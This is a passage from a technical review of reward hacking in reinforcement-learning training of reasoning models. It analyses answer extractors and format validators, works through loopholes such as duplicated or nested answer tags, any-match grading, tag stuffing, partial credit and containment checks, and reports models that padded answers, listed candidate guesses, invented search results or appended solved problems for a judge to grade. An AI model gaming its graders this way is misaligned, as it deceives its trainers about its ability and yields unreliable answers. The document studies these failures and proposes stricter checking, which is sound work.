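Tarek and Beheshti also had people and language models judge responses independently of the detectors. Fifteen people without clinical expertise compared responses from untrained Llama and from Llama trained with the new reward. They preferred the trained model's response in 74 of 150 comparisons and the untrained model's in 25. The comparison left out the model trained without the penalties, so it can't show what the penalties added. Two language models scored responses for reward hacking, and the correlation between their scores was about zero. One of them, MedGemma, marked as compliant a response that began with the answer section and opened its thinking section only after a paragraph of reasoning.

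### Does an early answer mean no reasoning took place?

When a model states its answer early in the thinking section, the sentences that follow didn't produce that answer. The model may still have worked it out internally while processing the question.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced such a case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. Before the model began its reply with "visual disturbances", its internal activity represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the most likely reply changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. The original reply therefore depended on a diagnosis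 that the model hadn't written down. Lindsey and colleagues call this a brief case study, and it used textbook symptoms.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer at each point in its thinking. On MMLU, a benchmark that mostly tests recall, the DeepSeek-R1 probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 responses. For those questions, stating the answer at once would match the model's internal state better than a long deliberation.

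On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started much less accurate than on MMLU and improved as the written reasoning progressed. For a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance even on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the thinking. The Med-RLVR model had three billion parameters, so Boppana and colleagues' results for large models may not apply to its early answers.

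Further evidence shows that written steps can be needed to reach the right answer. In tests reported in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models that eventually answered correctly could give the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time, so an answer written before the steps would usually have been wrong. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) treats committing to an answer early as a warning sign of shortcuts. It describes models that were trained with flawed data or a flawed verifier, learned to exploit the flaw, and lost reasoning ability.

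An explanation written after the answer is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers read a model's answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning, then pushed that activity towards a wrong answer. The model sometimes invented facts to support the new answer or gave reasons that didn't lead to it. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues changed a model's decision about whether to use a tool, and its written reasoning often justified the new decision.

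Answering before reasoning reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. *R-Log* (2025), which presents a model for analysing computer logs, trained one version to answer first so that the response could be cut off after the answer. This version ran nearly five times as fast, with a loss of performance that the paper considered tolerable. The loss was larger when the model had to interpret a log, where it could easily miss a small detail such as "1ms".

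Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct test for Med-RLVR, which would involve making the model from the fourth stage reason before answering and checking whether its accuracy improved. Their closest evidence is the finished model's eight-point lead over the model trained to answer with only a letter. That suggests written reasoning helped on unfamiliar questions, but the two models also learned by different methods, which could account for some or all of the gap.

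## Duplicated and nested tags and the answer extractor

The R1 template asks for one pair of answer tags, but a model can write several pairs and put a different guess in each. If the extractor rewards a correct guess in any pair, each extra pair gives the model another attempt at the question. If the extractor reads only one pair, the reward depends on which one it reads.

A duplicated block follows another block, a nested block sits inside one, and a stray tag has no partner. Think tags can also be duplicated, nested or stray, and a second closing think tag can change which part of the response the extractor returns as the answer.

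### Four extraction rules

An extractor can deal with several answer blocks in four ways:

- First match: grade the first block and ignore the others.
- Last match: grade the last block and ignore the others.
- Any match: grade every block and give the reward if at least one is right.
- Reject if more than one: give no answer reward unless the response has exactly one block.

Suppose a model responds to "How much is 5+4?" like this:

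```
‹think›
Maybe <answer>7</answer>
‹/think›
<answer>8 <answer>9</answer></answer>
```

A person sees three answer blocks: one in the thinking section, and a second block with a third nested inside it. The pattern `<answer>(.*?)</answer>` finds only two matches. The first captures `7`. The second starts at the outer opening tag and ends at the inner block's closing tag, so it captures `8 <answer>9`.

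The table shows the result for a reference answer of 9. An exact comparison requires the captured text to equal the reference, while a substring comparison only requires the text to contain it.

| Rule | Text graded | Exact comparison | Substring comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | `7` | Wrong | Wrong |
| Last match | `8 <answer>9` | Wrong | Right |
| Any match | Both captures | Wrong | Right |
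| Reject if more than one | None | No reward | No reward |

A substring comparison would also mark the nested block correct if the reference were 8, so the block contains two guesses. If the reference were 7, an extractor that takes the first match or accepts any match would reward a number that the model wrote only while thinking.

The rejection rule works here only if the code counts tags rather than pattern matches. The last line of the response has two opening tags but matches the pattern only once, so code that counts matches would accept that line on its own.

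Stray tags can also cause an honest response to fail. Suppose a model writes "I'll put the result in `<answer>` tags" in its thinking section and later gives `<answer>9</answer>`. With DOTALL on, the pattern's only match starts at the stray tag and runs through the rest of the reasoning to the 9. An extractor grades that long string whether it uses the first match, the last match or any match, and a tag counter rejects the response. An extractor that discards everything up to the closing think tag before looking for an answer avoids the problem.

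### What extra guesses earn

If each guess is right with probability p, independently of the others, any-match grading rewards a response with k guesses with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Independent guesses can repeat each other, but a model that writes all its guesses in one response can avoid repeats. On a multiple-choice question with four options, k different letters include the right one with probability k/4.

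| Guesses | Independent, each 5% likely to be right | Independent, each 25% likely to be right | Different letters out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 43.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 57.8% | 75% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 68.4% | 100% |

Each extra block with a new letter makes a blind guess more likely to succeed, and four blocks guarantee success. A model that writes three different letters without thinking would therefore earn more than one that reaches 60% accuracy by reasoning.

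First match and last match don't have this problem, because a blind guesser is right with probability p no matter how many blocks it writes. Only last match lets the model correct an early mistake, because first match scores the first attempt.

Some designers want several answers in one response. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to write K different candidates and gives a point for each correct one. When only one answer is correct, this is the same as rewarding pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. The designer chooses K, so the model can't raise its score by adding attempts. A separate format reward requires the candidates to differ, since three copies of a right answer would otherwise earn three points.

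*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) builds similar limits into its extractor. The code reads only the m numbered blocks that the prompt asks for, and during training it gives duplicates a score of zero. Zeroing duplicates matters for a reward that adds up the scores, but not for the paper's own method, which takes the highest score.

### Opposite rules for the same puzzle

Two libraries use opposite rules to extract answers to Countdown puzzles. Oumi, a training library, adapted its reward from TinyZero, Jiayi Pan's small reproduction of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its extractor takes the last match of `<answer>(.*?)</answer>` on the last line of the response. By default, a correct expression earns 1 and a wrong one earns a format score of 0.

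The parser in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.countdown* searches the whole response and takes the first match, with DOTALL on so that a match can span multiple lines. A wrong expression in answer tags earns a reward of 0.1.

Take the numbers 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98. The right answer is `44 + 19 + 35`, and a wrong one is `44 + 35 - 19`, which makes 60. With the default settings, the two functions give these scores:

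| End of the response | Oumi | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Right block, then a wrong block on the next line | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong block, then a right block on the next line | 1 | 0.1 |
| One right block, then a line break | 0 | 1 |
| One right block, with each tag on its own line | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows are false rejections, which occur because Oumi's extractor reads only the last line of the text. In one, the text ends with a line break, so the last line is empty. In the other, the closing tag is on its own line, so the extractor misses the expression above it.

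Keeping only the last line also has a benefit, because the extractor ignores drafts in the thinking section if the final answer is on a later line. PyTorch's parser, by contrast, grades the first block even if it is a draft. A model trained with that parser could earn full reward for a draft and then give the user a different answer.

Oumi's reward for GSM8K, a school maths dataset, also uses the last match, taking the last marked solution or, in its flexible mode, the last number in the response. A last-number rule was the most accurate of the three extractors compared in *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*.

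### Any-match code that never sees a second block

A GSM8K reward in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.gsm8k* contains an any-match rule. It gives the following points for a list of answers:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The list has exactly one answer | 5 |
| The list of thinking sections has exactly one entry | 5 |
| Any answer contains the reference | 10 |
| Any answer equals the reference | 20 |
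| The last answer equals the reference | 60 |

In practice, the list always has one entry, because the parser returns only the first answer block. Every response therefore gets both 5-point bonuses, even one with no tags, since an empty string also counts as one entry. Under GRPO, these 10 points cancel when the code subtracts the group average.

A response can still exploit the substring check within that single block. A block that lists the numbers from 1 to 100 contains any reference answer in that range, so it earns 20 points in total. An ordinary wrong answer earns 10, and a right one earns 100. If every other response in the group is wrong, GRPO makes the list more likely.

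According to its description, the parser returns lists of strings, but the code returns single strings. A developer who changed the code to match the description would activate the any-match rule. A response with a right answer followed by a wrong one would lose 5 points for having two answers, gain 30 for containing the right one, and score 35 in total.

This function uses an XML parser, not a regular expression, so it handles nesting differently. It looks for answer tags only at the top level, so on the "5+4" response it skips the 7 and reads the text before the nested tag, which is an 8 and a space. But it needs valid XML. If the reasoning contains `x < 5`, the parser treats the less-than sign as the start of a tag and fails, so even a correct answer gets only the constant 10 points.

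### Two closing think tags

TRL's `reasoning_accuracy_reward` grades only the text after the last closing think tag, a rule that Hugging Face also documents for version 1.3.0 of the library. The pattern in the matching validator, `think_format_reward`, forbids a second opening think tag but not a second closing one:

`^‹think›(?!.*‹think›)(.*?)‹/think›.*$`

Now take a response with one opening think tag and two closing ones:

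`‹think›Add them.‹/think›\boxed{8}‹/think›\boxed{9}`

The lookahead finds no second opening tag, because the slash in a closing tag keeps it from matching. The lazy group stops at the first closing tag and the final `.*$` matches the rest, including the second closing tag, so the response earns the full format reward.

The validator therefore takes "Add them." as the thinking section and the 8 as part of the answer. The extractor cuts at the second closing tag and grades only the 9, so the 8 does not affect the score and the model also earns the full answer reward.

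Software that serves the model to users may split the response in yet another way. The parser in vLLM's *basic_parsers* splits at the first closing tag, so users would see the 8, a leftover tag and then the 9 as the model's reply, although training rewarded only the 9. This mismatch lets the model reason a second time in text that users will read as the answer, but it doesn't give the model an extra attempt. The hybrid model in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* that hid its reasoning in the answer section produced this layout.

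The ThinkParser class in Verifiers follows the same rule. Its documentation includes an example with two complete thinking sections and text between them, and the parser returns only the final sentence. The separate format check allows only one thinking section, so it scores that example 0. With the documentation's example weights, a correct answer after two thinking sections still earns 1 out of a possible 1.1.

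### Greedy and lazy patterns

The maths example in EasyR1, a training framework, comes in a file with ByteDance's copyright notice. Its validator applies this pattern with `fullmatch` and DOTALL:

`‹think›.*‹/think›.*\\boxed\{.*\}.*`

Each `.*` is greedy and can take in further tags. The pattern needs an opening think tag at the start and, somewhere later, a closing think tag followed by a box. It accepts this response:

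`‹think›Try both.‹/think›\boxed{8} ‹think›Or not.‹/think› \boxed{9}`

The code adds 0.9 times the answer reward to 0.1 times the format reward, so this response gets 0.1 for format whichever number is right. A function from another package, mathruler, chooses which box to grade. EasyR1 passes it the entire response, including the thinking section, so a box there is also a candidate.

Making the pattern lazy doesn't solve this. The Fireworks AI pattern from the "5+4" example ends with a lazy group and an anchor, `<answer>\n.*?</answer>$`. If a response in the right layout ends with two consecutive answer blocks, the lazy group runs past the first block to the final closing tag, because the dollar sign requires the end of the text. The validator returns 1, and the extractor could take its answer from either block. Finding these gaps in the code by hand doesn't show that any model has exploited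 them.

### Counting every tag

Logic-RL's once-only rule closes these gaps. A routine in that style works on the whole response:

1. Count each of the four tags (opening and closing, for thinking and answers) and fail the response unless every count is 1.
2. Find the position of each tag and fail the response unless the thinking section opens and closes before the answer section does.

The three-block "5+4" response fails at the first step because it has three opening answer tags, and the response with two closing think tags fails there too. No passing response can contain nested blocks, because nesting requires a second pair of tags. A passing response has only one answer block, so an extractor grades the same block whether it uses the first match, the last match or any match.

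The routine ignores text outside the two sections, so it would accept a paragraph of reasoning before the opening think tag, as the Med-RLVR validator apparently did. It also rejects a response that mentions an answer tag during planning, even when the model isn't gaming the format. Under Logic-RL's scores, that rejection lowers the reward by six points.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) uses a similar check for models that call software tools. When a tool-call section is required, its opening and closing tags must each appear exactly once, but the section can contain several calls. To score parameters, the code compares each reference call with all the unmatched calls to the same tool and keeps the best result. A model could therefore guess at a city by writing three calls with different cities inside one pair of tags. The extra calls should lower the score for matching tool names,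 but they raise the chance that one call has the right value.

A tag count limits the number of tagged blocks, but a model can still put several guesses in one block if the code that checks the answer allows it. *Asking like Socrates* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about satellite and aerial images, accepts a set of letters as an answer. Its score penalises extra letters as well as missing ones, so naming every option doesn't guarantee full marks. The code also accepts an empty answer, meaning that no option applies. If the score is the share of options the model classifies correctly, an empty answer scores 0.75 on a question with one right letter out of four, while one blind guess scores 0.625 on average.

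### A model that kept answering

Malhotra and Ding, in *Making RLOO Learn From Better Signals*, measured what a model does when nothing stops it after its first answer. In this Stanford course project, they used a 0.5B Qwen model that had learned Countdown from worked examples. It wrote an average of 3.95 answer tags per response. They sampled 800 responses, 16 for each of 50 puzzles, and graded them in two ways:

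| Grading rule | Responses marked correct |
|---|---|
| Last match | 30.4% |
| First block that the checker verifies (any match) | 39.8% |

The difference is 75 responses that contained a right answer but ended with a wrong one. In one of them, the model solved the 98 puzzle twice, then gave `(35 + 19) + (44 - 35)` as another solution. That expression equals 63, so the response scored 0.1. It would have scored 1 if the extractor had taken the first match.

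The gain from any-match grading is much smaller than the formula predicts, partly because some puzzles are much harder than others. Four independent guesses, each with a 30.4% chance of being right, would include a right one about 77% of the time. When the same model gave four separate responses to a puzzle, at least one was right 59% of the time, and with two responses the figure was 46%. Four answers within one response therefore included a right one less often than two separate responses did, presumably because the model tends to repeat itself or build on its own mistakes. However, this model had not trained with an any-match reward, which could teach it to vary its guesses.

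Malhotra and Ding's method, VCC-RLOO, lets responses run past the first answer and checks every answer block. When it finds a right answer, it cuts the response there and trains the model to prefer the shortened version to the full one, or to another response that never reached a right answer. This preference is a small addition to RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. The main reward still depends on the last answer, not on whether any answer in the response is right.

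They also tried a "commit" reward, which falls as the model writes more text after its first right answer. If that answer ends at position e in a response of length L, the reward is

$$1 - \frac{L - e}{L} = \frac{e}{L}$$

with the format score as a minimum. A 1,000-token response whose first right answer ends at token 400 earns 0.4, and one that stops right after that answer earns 1. Wrong answers before it cost nothing, so a model could guess until it found a right one and then stop. In Countdown, a model can check its own arithmetic, which makes this a reasonable way to solve a puzzle. On a multiple-choice question, it would pay for listing letters.

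| Training | Correct responses | Puzzles solved at least once in 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 30.4% | 74% |
| RLOO with ordinary reward | 30.6% | 78% |
| Commit reward | 29.3% | 80% |
| Commit reward and preference | 31.3% | 80% |
| Ordinary reward and preference | 32.6% | 78% |

With only 50 test puzzles, these differences could be due to chance, and Malhotra and Ding say the results are not statistically conclusive. Another of their RLOO runs, without the preference, reached 49.6% correct responses, well above every row in the table. The measurement before training gives a firmer result, showing that a last-match rule can miss correct answers when a model keeps generating text after answering.

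### Repetition and guessing in training runs

A model often repeats its answer before reinforcement learning starts. Malhotra and Ding's model did so after learning from worked examples. At the same stage, the model in *Binary Beats Tiered* repeatedly wrote "The answer is: 126". This didn't affect grading because the extractor took the first number, and repeating one number adds no new guesses. Xin and colleagues saw similar repetition, including stacks of boxes, at the start of training. The reward didn't cause the repetition in any of these cases, so none of them is an exploit.

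Logic-RL's list of hacks includes repeated guessing. The other clear cases come from rewards that accept a right answer anywhere in a longer text, so the model needs no extra tags. *R1-Searcher* (2025) and *ZeroSearch* (2025) both trained models to answer questions with a search tool. When *R1-Searcher* checked only whether the response contained the reference answer, the model often wrote long responses that included it among irrelevant material. In preliminary runs, *ZeroSearch* found that the model wrote very long answers to raise its chance of including the right one. The paper calls its reward exact match, but a strict comparison would give a long answer no reward, so the code presumably accepted partial matches.

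Both papers preferred an F1 reward, which also counts the unneeded words:

$$r = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

This discourages long answers, but it can still reward hedging. Suppose four one-word answers are equally likely. A single guess earns 0.25 on average, whereas listing all four earns 2/(4 + 1) = 0.4 every time. Adding a second candidate raises the expected reward whenever it is more than half as likely as the first. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) still uses the simpler containment check, which gives the answer reward when the final answer contains the reference, so a list that includes the right answer would earn the full answer reward.

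Models have learned to list candidates on other tasks too. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names the emotions in a video wrote long lists of emotion words, because each extra word could match the reference and the reward didn't penalize synonyms. The researchers added penalties for answers longer than the reference. One multiplies the reward by the reference length divided by the answer length, so an eight-word answer would keep a quarter of the reward if the reference had two words.

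*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested how much such a correction matters. A model trained to use chemistry tools was rewarded for recall, the share of required tools it called, and learned to call everything. Its F1 score for choosing tools was 32.8. With a reward that also penalized unnecessary calls, the score was 95.4, and the number of calls was within 0.1 of the correct number on average.

Repeating the same item can also raise the reward if the code credits each copy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded their similarity to human critiques. With a recall reward, the model wrote too many critiques. The researchers switched to F1, but late in a longer run the model began repeating identical critiques. The similarity reward rose while the reward for correct final judgments fell. The researchers then instructed the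 language model measuring similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

*R1-Searcher* also reports an exploit with stray tags. Its model was supposed to write a search query and then receive documents between special tags, but it learned to write the document tags itself, without a query, and fill them with invented text. The extractor can't detect this because the answer may still be in a single, well-formed block, so the validator has to check that every document section follows a real query.

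## Tag stuffing and partial credit for tags

Many designers give a fraction of the format reward for each required tag, so a response with three of four required tags scores higher than one with two. Partial credit helps a model learn the layout, but it can also reward tag stuffing, in which a model emits tags only because they earn reward or packs many candidate answers between them.

### Why designers pay for single tags

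Suppose an untrained model writes the full layout in 1% of its responses. With an all-or-nothing check, about 92% of groups of eight contain no passing response, so the model learns nothing about the format from them. Partial credit gives a higher reward to responses with more of the tags. For example, if all eight answers are wrong, and six responses have two of the four tags while the other two have three, the two with three tags get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. Over many updates, the model can learn the third tag and then the fourth.

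A run that started well can also fail when all the outputs get the same reward. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains models to read evidence over several turns, describes a GRPO run in which every output at steps 150 to 200 had unclosed tags and no answer tags. All the advantages were zero, so the model had no signal to help it recover. The outputs may still have differed in which tags they contained, and partial credit could have given them different rewards on that basis.

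Designers give similar reasons for partial credit. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025), which trains models to write Prolog programs, awards 0.125 per tag as an "early-stage signal". *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives a small bonus for matching a loose pattern and a larger one for matching a strict pattern, so that the model can match the loose one first. *ZeroSearch*, by contrast, has no format reward because its model wrote well-formed responses without one.

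### Five strings and three checks

A common form of partial credit is `tag_count_reward`, which *SATQuest* adapted from Open R1 and prints in full. It runs this test for the opening think tag and repeats it for the other three tags:

```
if text.count("‹think›") == 1:
    count += 0.25
```

Fireworks AI offers a function with the same name that works for any list of tags. A looser version would check only whether each tag is present, no matter how many times it appears.

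SATQuest's other format reward measures coverage, the share of the response that matches its pattern of a thinking section followed by an answer section. Here are five responses to "How much is 5+4?":

| Response | Each tag exactly once | Each tag present | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `‹think›5 plus 4 is 9.‹/think›<answer>9</answer>` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `‹think›‹/think›<answer></answer>` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
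| `</answer><answer>‹/think›‹think›` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `‹think›5 plus 4 is 9.‹/think›<answer><answer>9</answer>` | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| `‹think›5 plus 4 is 9.<answer>9</answer>` | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The tag count gives full marks to the empty skeleton in the second row and the reversed tags in the third because it doesn't depend on the text between the tags or on their positions. A second complete answer block would lower the reward by 0.5, since two tags would appear twice. Under the presence check, a model can add blocks without this penalty. Extra blocks don't increase the format reward under either check, and they help only if the extractor rewards extra guesses, as any-match grading does.

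Coverage catches the reversed tags and the missing tag because the pattern finds no match. But the pattern matches all 32 characters of the empty skeleton, so the skeleton scores 32/32 = 1. The doubled opening tag also passes, because the lazy wildcard after the first opening answer tag also matches the second.

The coverage score can also reward padding. Suppose a response has 100 characters of introduction followed by 100 characters of tagged text, so its coverage is 0.5. Adding 800 characters of filler to the thinking section raises the score to 0.9. Deleting the introduction would raise it to 1, but if the model keeps the introduction, every extra word inside the tags increases its score.

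SATQuest gives each format reward a weight of 0.05, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer. A response with the required tags and nothing inside them therefore earns 0.1 in total, the same as careful reasoning in the same tags that ends in a wrong answer. If no response in the group is correct, only the format rewards can differ, and GRPO cancels their small weight when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

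### What stricter counts leave open

*Balanced Thinking* (2026), a training method for models that handle images, gives 0.25 only for a correctly placed tag, which should exclude the reversed tags. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) requires six tags, adding 0.5 for each one that appears exactly once and subtracting 0.5 for each one that doesn't. It adds another point for correct order, and adds or subtracts points for how the response starts and ends. A response with no tags scores −5. A perfect response scores 5, as does a response with six correctly ordered tags and nothing between them.

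In *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026), any duplicated tag lowers the format score to −0.5, while four well-formed tags earn 1.5. Further points for layout and calculation steps bring the maximum for structure to 3.5, compared with 4 for a correct answer. The paper's example of a correct answer with no tags scores 4.1. A response with full structure would score 3 or 3.5 if its answer were clearly wrong, but 5 if its answer were within 10% of the right number, which is more than the correct answer without tags.

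Some designs check for content in one part of the reward but not in the others. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models for hospital decision support, adds separate scores for medical quality, format and tags. If the reasoning or answer is empty, the quality score is 0, but the response can still get tag credit. For models that don't use answer tags, each think tag gets 0.4 and any text after the thinking section gets 0.2, so an empty thinking section followed by one word gets full tag credit. An optional extra reward counts step markers, such as bullet points, inside the thinking section, and three are enough for full marks.

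A reward in MaxEnt-GRPO's *maxent_grpo.rewards* (2025) makes partial credit depend on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 in the full layout and at most 0.5 in an incomplete one, scaled by its tags. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if it has all four tags and nothing otherwise. The model therefore can't earn reward by putting a few tags around a wrong answer, but it also loses the early signal that partial credit was supposed to provide.

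### Half credit for an incomplete format

Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, compare written reasoning with reasoning in a model's internal vectors. For written reasoning, their format reward is 1 for the full layout, 0.5 if one part is missing, and 0 otherwise. The missing part is probably the box around the final answer, which they look for inside the answer section during evaluation.

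Half credit changes which responses the model learns from. In a group of eight wrong answers, four with the incomplete format and four with no format, the incomplete responses get an advantage of +1, the same as fully formatted responses would get in their place. If the other four instead have the full format, the incomplete responses get −1. Half credit therefore helps the model reach the full format only if the model sometimes writes the missing part. If it never does, every response eventually earns 0.5 and the format reward no longer provides a training signal.

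If the format and accuracy rewards have equal weights, a right answer in the incomplete format scores 1.5, more than the 1 for a wrong answer in the full format. That ordering is sensible, but a response with an empty thinking section and any unboxed guess could still get the half point for incomplete formatting.

In this run, the written-reasoning model's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 72.6% on GSM8K and from 22.0% to 38.7% on MATH-500, and its GSM8K responses roughly doubled in length, to 216 tokens. A model that had learned to collect half credit with empty sections would not have produced those results.

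### Right answers hidden in a list

A model can also stuff the answer section with guesses. Some answer rewards use a containment check, which gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the extracted text. Designers use this check to accept reasonable answers such as "9 apples" when the reference is 9, but it also accepts a list of guesses that includes 9.

In PyTorch's GSM8K reward, `reward_contained` gives 10 points when the model's answer contains the reference answer. The check compares characters rather than numbers, so a wrong answer of 19 gets the points when the reference is 9. A string of 101 digits can contain every two-digit number, so it would match any two-digit reference.

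The code doesn't strip spaces before the exact comparison, so `<answer>9</answer>` scores 100, while `<answer> 9 </answer>` scores only 20, the same as a list of every number from 1 to 100. The R1 template has spaces in those places, so a model that copies its layout can lose most of the reward for a right answer.

Whether training makes a list of candidate answers more likely depends on the other scores in its group. Suppose one response lists candidates and scores 20, one is exactly right and scores 100, and the rest are wrong and score 10. In a group of eight, the average is 22.5, so the list scores below average and becomes less likely. In a group of sixteen, the average is 16.25, so the list becomes more likely even though the model has found the right answer.

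A containment check can also fail when it tests whether the reference contains the answer. A personal training script, *qwen-trainer-scripts / rewards.py*, gives partial credit if the answer contains the reference or the reference contains the answer. Python treats an empty string as part of every string, so an empty answer block earns partial credit, while a guess of 8 earns none if the reference is 9.

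Models have learned to pad their answers under rewards like these. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, trained a search model with a recall reward, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The model added a lot of irrelevant information. They then subtracted a length penalty:

$$0.2 \times \min\left(\max\left(\log_2 \frac{\text{answer length}}{8 \times \text{reference length}},\ 0\right),\ 4\right)$$

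Answers became much shorter, but the model still gamed the reward by listing candidates. The formula penalizes an answer only when it is more than eight times as long as the reference, so with a two-word reference, the model can list eight two-word candidates without a penalty. The penalty is at most 0.8, so even an extremely long answer keeps 0.2 if it contains the reference.

The table compares several rewards when four one-word answers are equally likely. The fourth row uses the length-ratio penalty from *AffectGPT-RL*.

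| Reward | One guess | All four listed |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 0.25 | 1 |
| Recall with the MaskSearch penalty | 0.25 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Containment with the AffectGPT-RL penalty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact match | 0.25 | 0 |

The AffectGPT-RL penalty removes the gain from listing several guesses but doesn't make listing them worse than giving one, so the reward doesn't favor a single guess. Another penalty in the same paper divides the logarithm of the reference's length by the logarithm of the answer's length. With a one-word reference, it gives 0 for any longer answer, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

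Exact match did badly in training, although it looks safest in the table. *R1-Searcher* compared three answer rewards on three sets of questions. Models trained with exact match gave answers that contained the reference 39.7% of the time, compared with 59.5% for containment and 60.6% for F1. Longer answers are more likely to pass that test, but the containment-trained model also matched the reference exactly on 53.4% of the questions in one set, HotpotQA, compared with 58.0% for F1. So although padding was common, more than half of the containment-trained model's answers there had none.

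Wu and colleagues chose a language model as judge. The judge-trained model scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained with the recall reward and 19.48 points higher than the one trained with the penalised version, although the same judge provided both the reward and the test score, which favours the judge-trained model. Judges can also be gamed. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a small model's judged accuracy on unfamiliar questions rose from about 5% to 95% after it adopted a style with headings, bullets and bold text. Only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer, so this containment check, though easy to game as a reward, showed that the judge was far too generous.

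### Which exploits have models learned?

None of these papers reports a model that learned to write the empty four-tag skeleton or the reversed tags to collect partial credit. Both loopholes are known only from the code. SATQuest's results suggest that the skeleton did not become the usual response, since responses grew longer during training and accuracy improved. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one type of puzzle rose from 12.9% to 70.8%.

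Other runs show a mismatch between reward and accuracy without showing what caused it. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) combined partial credit for tags with other rewards. On GSM8K, their 7B model earned the highest reward, but a 1.5B model was the most accurate. The smaller model wrote responses about three times as long and often hit the length limit. It may have lost tag credit because some responses were cut off before the closing tag, which would be a format failure rather than gaming.

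In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which trains a medical search agent, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. Awarding the format score only for correct answers made both rise. The paper calls the earlier pattern reward hacking, but its curves don't show whether the model emptied its sections of content or learned the format first.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes models gaming a reward that, like SATQuest's coverage score, was a fraction. The models wrote their solutions in step tags, a second model judged each step, and the reward was the fraction of steps judged correct. A ten-step solution with one mistake would earn 0.9. The models learned to put the whole solution inside a single pair of step tags, so that one favourable judgment earned the full reward of 1.

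The same paper reports a more damaging exploit in runs that didn't limit responses to one answer block and one box. The models appended unrelated problems that they had already solved, and the judge graded those instead. Training reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

Models don't always exploit a loophole in their reward. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audited a model trained with a reward of 3 points for writing at least three lines in the thinking section, regardless of their content. The model averaged 6.13 lines on GSM8K, about twice the required minimum. Correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). Empty padding probably wouldn't have produced that pattern, though the paper acknowledges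 that its audit can't rule out subtler gaming.

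## Tightening the rules without opening new loopholes

Many of these loopholes exist because the validator and the extractor parse a response separately, so a model can satisfy each with a different part of it. A designer can close such gaps by parsing the response once and using the result for both validation and extraction. This enforces the layout completely, but it can't verify that the thinking section contains reasoning. Strict format rules have also sometimes damaged training.

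### One reading for both jobs

NVIDIA's function for combining rewards gives the whole response to each reward function and weights the results, so the answer check has no information about which block the format check approved. Kazakov and Javat's code strips out the tags before it looks for the last box, so a boxed answer in the thinking section earns the accuracy reward if the answer section has no box.

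The checker below reads the response from left to right and accepts only one order of tags:

```
ORDER = [‹think›, ‹/think›, <answer>, </answer>]

parse(prompt, response):
    seen = 1 if prompt ends with ‹think› else 0
    text = ["", "", "", "", ""]
    for piece in split_at_tags(response):
        if piece is a tag:
            if seen == 4 or piece != ORDER[seen]: return FAIL
            seen = seen + 1
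        else:
            text[seen] = piece
    if seen < 4: return FAIL
    before, thinking, between, answer, after = text
    if before, between or after is not blank: return FAIL
    if thinking or answer is blank: return FAIL
    return answer

reward(prompt, response, reference):
    answer = parse(prompt, response)
    if answer == FAIL: return 0
    return 1 if strip(answer) == reference else 0
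```

The first step splits the response at every tag and keeps the tags as separate pieces. The variable `seen` counts the tags so far, which determines which tag must come next and which slot any text goes into. Text before the first tag goes into slot 0, the thinking section into slot 1, text between the sections into slot 2, the answer section into slot 3, and everything after it into slot 4. The response fails as soon as a tag appears out of order.

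If the prompt already ends with an opening think tag, `seen` starts at 1 and the model's first words count as part of the thinking section. The code checks the finished prompt, ignoring spaces and line breaks at the end, so it avoids the fault in Open R1's validator, which required the model to write a tag that the chat template had already supplied.

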